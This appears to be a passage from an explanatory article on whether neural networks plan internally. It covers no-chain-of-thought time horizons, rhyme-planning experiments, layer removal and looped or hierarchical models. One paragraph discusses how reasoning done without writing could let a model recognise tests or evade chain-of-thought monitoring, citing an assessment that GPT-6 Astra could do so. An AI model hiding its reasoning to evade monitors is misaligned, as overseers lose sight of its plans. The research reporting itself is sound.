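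Skipping the thinking stage also leaves a lot of reasoning in place, because the model still works through the problem step by step in its solution. On the programming problems, it wrote nearly as much as before. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes models that resume their reasoning after an instruction to skip it, sometimes without marking it as thinking. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) uses this tendency to train models to answer easy questions directly and recover the missing steps on hard ones. Anyone who runs this ablation has to read the output to check that the reasoning is gone.

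Ma and colleagues also tested Qwen-32B-Instruct, a model with the same architecture but no special training in this kind of reasoning. On theorem proving, programming and the AIME mathematics competition, it did much worse than the reasoning model without its thinking stage. Similarly, training the robot model π0.5 to name subtasks helped even when it skipped that step during the test. In both cases, training in planning seems to have improved the network's performance when it writes no plan. The two language models also differed in other parts of their training, so the comparison between them is only suggestive.

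*AdaptThink* (2025) found that the thinking stage brings notable benefits only on hard problems. According to *Post-Reasoning* (2026), extra reasoning generally helps with arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games, but adds little to simple factual questions and can make the answers worse.

### Answering immediately

In a stricter test, the model must answer immediately, without writing out any steps. If the answer is one token long, the model has to compute it in a single forward pass, in which the text goes through the layers once, from first to last. Each layer can use the results of earlier layers but can't send anything back to them. Written reasoning gets around this limit because every token the model writes goes back in at the first layer.

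Researchers express the results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. They fit a curve to the model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b* log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *b* is negative, so success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The horizon is the value of *t* at which the probability of success is one half, which occurs when *a* + *b* log *t* = 0.

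*Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, December 2025) estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes on mathematics problems and that such horizons were doubling every nine months. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning.) *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) summarises a broader study from June 2026, which covered 14 models and 43 sets of tasks. In that study, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Horizons had doubled roughly once a year since 2019 and would reach seven minutes by 2028 if that trend continued. On software tasks where models could reason in writing, horizons had doubled about twice as fast.

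GPT-6 Astra probably passed that level three months later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra on competition mathematics, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warns that the estimate may be too high if Astra's training data contained the problems.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes an attempt to repeat the June measurements with 37 of the sets. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten of them, so the tests contained too few hard tasks to show where it starts to fail. On the sets with short answers, the curve gave a horizon of two and a half hours, with enormous uncertainty. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of tasks, each taking a person between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes,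 with a range of 8 minutes to an hour.

The result depends heavily on that assumption. A reader who commented on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* thought Astra might well succeed on about half of new tasks lasting two to four hours. The reader preferred to say only that its horizon was probably above eight minutes. The estimated horizon also falls from 19 minutes to a minute and a half if the required success rate rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

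The scores are also uneven, which a single horizon does not show. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without written reasoning. Solving an ARC-AGI puzzle means finding the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, and KenKen is a number puzzle similar to sudoku.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 28 | 92 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1 | 55 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
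| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |
| KenKen | 3 | 15 |

Astra had a different prompt, which helped stop it from reasoning in writing, so the comparison is not exact. But this difference is unlikely to explain a rise from 1 to 55 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

When the researchers put the numbers from 1 to 500 after each mathematics problem, Astra's score rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but the network does some calculation at every token, and later tokens can use the results. The amount of computation the model can do therefore still depends on the length of the text, even when written reasoning is banned.

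### Counting the steps

The time a person needs to answer a question is a poor guide to how many steps a model can take without written reasoning. Subramani tested this with new questions in which each answer leads to the next. To answer one of them, a model must identify the inventor that Belgrade's airport honours, count the letters in the surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Subramani then made the question longer by describing Belgrade instead of naming it. The models were asked each question 20 or 50 times and had to answer immediately. OpenAI's software showed that they had used no reasoning tokens.

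| How the question identified Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As above, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As above, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five steps when some require uncommon facts, and Sol two or three. A person who already knew the facts could answer the longest version in under two minutes, yet Astra usually got it wrong. Astra did much better when it did not have to recall obscure facts, scoring perfectly on a separate lookup test of up to ten steps.

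These measurements matter for safety because developers read a model's written reasoning to detect harmful plans. Ward and colleagues think three minutes of unwritten reasoning might be enough for a model to recognise that it is being tested or decide whether to comply with an instruction, but probably not enough for long-term scheming. The UK AI Security Institute concluded that Astra's abilities could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether Astra would succeed. If a model writes no reasoning, that is therefore weak evidence that it has not planned anything.

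### Changing a rhyme before the model writes it

Researchers can also look for a plan inside the network and interfere with it. The best-known example is an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic published in March 2025 in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. According to the overview *how a llm thinks*, when the model writes rhyming verse, it seems to choose the rhyming word first and then write a line that leads to it, even though it writes one token at a time.

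The researchers asked the model for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". To see how, they built a more readable approximation of the network out of features, patterns of activity that each tend to correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model began writing the second.

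The researchers then changed the activity at that point in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit", which also rhymes. When they suppressed "rabbit" and added "green", the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and did not rhyme. The words before the ending also changed, so the planned word had been influencing the whole line.

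The model still wrote a coherent line when the experimenters suppressed "rabbit" and when they added "green". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model still had a plan, because "habit" was available to take its place. Adding "green" resembles shining a laser on a descending neuron, because the experimenters supplied the command and the rest of the network carried it out. Neither change shows what the model would write if it could not plan an ending at all.

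This technique requires a lot of work for each model. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler one, which adds, at the end of the first line, a pattern of activity associated with a particular rhyme. This changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it in many models, so the effect is not limited to Claude.

Other evidence suggests that most models may not depend on such a plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui studied three families of models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. They trained a simple classifier to predict the coming rhyme from a model's activity at the end of the first line, which worked in all three families and worked better in larger models. To test whether this information affected the writing, they used activation patching, which replaces activity in one run of a model with activity from another, and found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on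 the information.

The two studies may both be right. Strong artificial activity can push a model towards a rhyme even if the model normally does something else, such as attending to the first line when it reaches the end of the second. Biologists have the same problem with command-like neurons, some of which trigger a behaviour when active but make no obvious difference when silent. The classifier's success is even weaker evidence, because a network can contain information that it never uses.

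A planned rhyme also covers only one line. Xu (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, looked for the final answer in a model's internal activity while it was still reasoning in writing. Early activity sometimes roughly indicated the answer, but it reflected familiar patterns more than a precise plan. On problems that combine several steps, a clear sign of the answer appeared only near the end, so the written steps probably helped produce the answer rather than just reporting a finished plan.

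### Removing layers

Deleting part of the network is closer to surgery. A language model usually has dozens of layers, each of which adds something to a running total called the residual stream. If *x*ₗ is the total that enters layer *l*, and *f*ₗ(*x*ₗ) is what the layer adds, then

*x*ₗ₊₁ = *x*ₗ + *f*ₗ(*x*ₗ)

When an engineer removes the layer, *x*ₗ passes unchanged to the next one. Later layers still receive everything the earlier ones contributed, so the network can keep working, whereas a pipeline would break if it lost a stage.

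*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) showed that some language models could lose up to half their layers before their scores on question-answering tests fell sharply. The researchers removed blocks of neighbouring layers whose output differed little from their input, mostly in the deeper part of the network, then gave the model a little extra training to repair the damage. The results therefore reflect what a shortened network can relearn as well as what it could already do. Cockroaches with a cut neck also changed in the days after surgery, but without any training to help them compensate.

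Question answering is also a relatively easy test, since a model can recall a fact in one step. In a question like the one about Belgrade's airport, however, each step needs the result of the one before. If the model works out which fact it needs only after the layers that store it, it can't go back to retrieve it. Removing layers leaves even fewer in which to complete the steps. Reasoning in several steps should therefore fail before simple recall, although a model that recalls a whole sequence from its training data could be an exception.

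Models also differ in how many layers they can lose. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) describes a test in which researchers skipped more and more layers in eight models and measured how well each still predicted ordinary text. They also measured how much of its depth each model effectively uses. Models that used a smaller share tolerated the loss of more layers, a result the researchers call suggestive. The same measure was worse than a simpler one at predicting which individual layers a model could spare.

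Later layers can also make up for a missing one. Each layer calculates its contribution from the total it receives, so if an earlier layer's contribution is missing, a later layer may add more of the same information. Google DeepMind researchers reported this in 2023 and called it the Hydra effect. The compensation happens during the same forward pass, without retraining. The simulated fly cord compensated in a similar way when other inhibitory neurons took over from I1.

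Compensation makes it hard to say where in the network an ability lies. If removing a layer does no harm, the layer may still have been doing the job until another took over. If removing it does a lot of harm, later layers may be failing because their input is unlike any in training. To locate planning in a particular layer, a researcher needs to show that changing that layer's activity alters the plan in a specific way, as the rhyme experiments did.

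### Repeating layers

Engineers can also build a looped transformer, which, as Raschka explains, sends the output of a stack of layers back through the same stack. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model released in July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice, which gives it 44 steps of computation without the weights of 22 more layers.

According to a news report that OpenAI has not confirmed, GPT-6 Astra loops through the same layers more than once. Raschka considers this highly likely but attributes most of Astra's success to better training and data. Subramani suggests that looping would explain why Astra answers multi-step questions so well, since a second pass gives the model another chance to retrieve facts from its early layers. OpenAI's chief scientist has said only that Astra's depth of computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If the report is right, removing a layer from Astra would remove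 it from every pass, which could do more damage than removing one from an ordinary network.

### A network with a labelled planner

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a small, brain-inspired network, usually called HRM. It has a slow high-level module that is meant to guide a fast low-level module, which does the detailed computation. HRM has only 27 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, while large language models have many billions.

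Each module keeps its own internal state, *z*_H for the high-level module and *z*_L for the low-level one. With *x* as the puzzle, the updates are

*z*_L ← *f*_L(*z*_L, *z*_H, *x*) at every step

*z*_H ← *f*_H(*z*_H, *z*_L) at every second step

After four low-level and two high-level updates, the network can start another round from the states it has reached. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that the two modules have the same internal design, with four layers each. They differ mainly in how often they update and what input they receive. The low-level module receives the puzzle directly, while the high-level module receives it only through *z*_L. This arrangement does not guarantee that the high-level module will learn to plan.

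HRM attracted a lot of attention in 2025 because it scored 41 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 after training on only about 1,000 tasks. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports that HRM scored 32 per cent on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2 per cent on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Replacing its two modules with an ordinary transformer (the standard design for language models) of about the same size changed the score by no more than about five percentage points. The repeated rounds mattered much more, as letting the network refine its first answer just once raised its score by 13 points.

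*Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025), a later paper with almost the same title, tested the hierarchy more directly by leaving out the high-level module and doubling the low-level one to eight layers. The network stayed the same size but had only one state, which it updated at every step. It performed about as well as the original.

They trained this version from scratch, so the result shows that a network can learn the puzzles without two levels, but not that the high-level module did nothing in the original. Deleting that module from a trained HRM would be a poor test. Each round's result is the module's final state (*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, 2026), so the network would lose its output whether or not the module had been planning.

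The Tiny Recursive Model, which built on HRM, replaced HRM's two modules with one small network that repeatedly improves its answer. ARC Prize reports that in 2025 it scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 with only 7 million parameters. GPT-6 Astra has since scored far higher without written reasoning, although it is a general-purpose model and the tests did not use exactly the same tasks. The small networks are still useful for studying which parts of a design matter.

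Some of the Tiny Recursive Model's score comes from outside the network. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that voting among 1,000 answers to altered versions of each puzzle raised the score by almost 11 percentage points over a single answer. The model also needed the correct label identifying each puzzle, because the grids alone were not enough. By contrast, some robot policies still picked up the right object when researchers left the instruction blank, because the scene was enough to trigger the practised movement.
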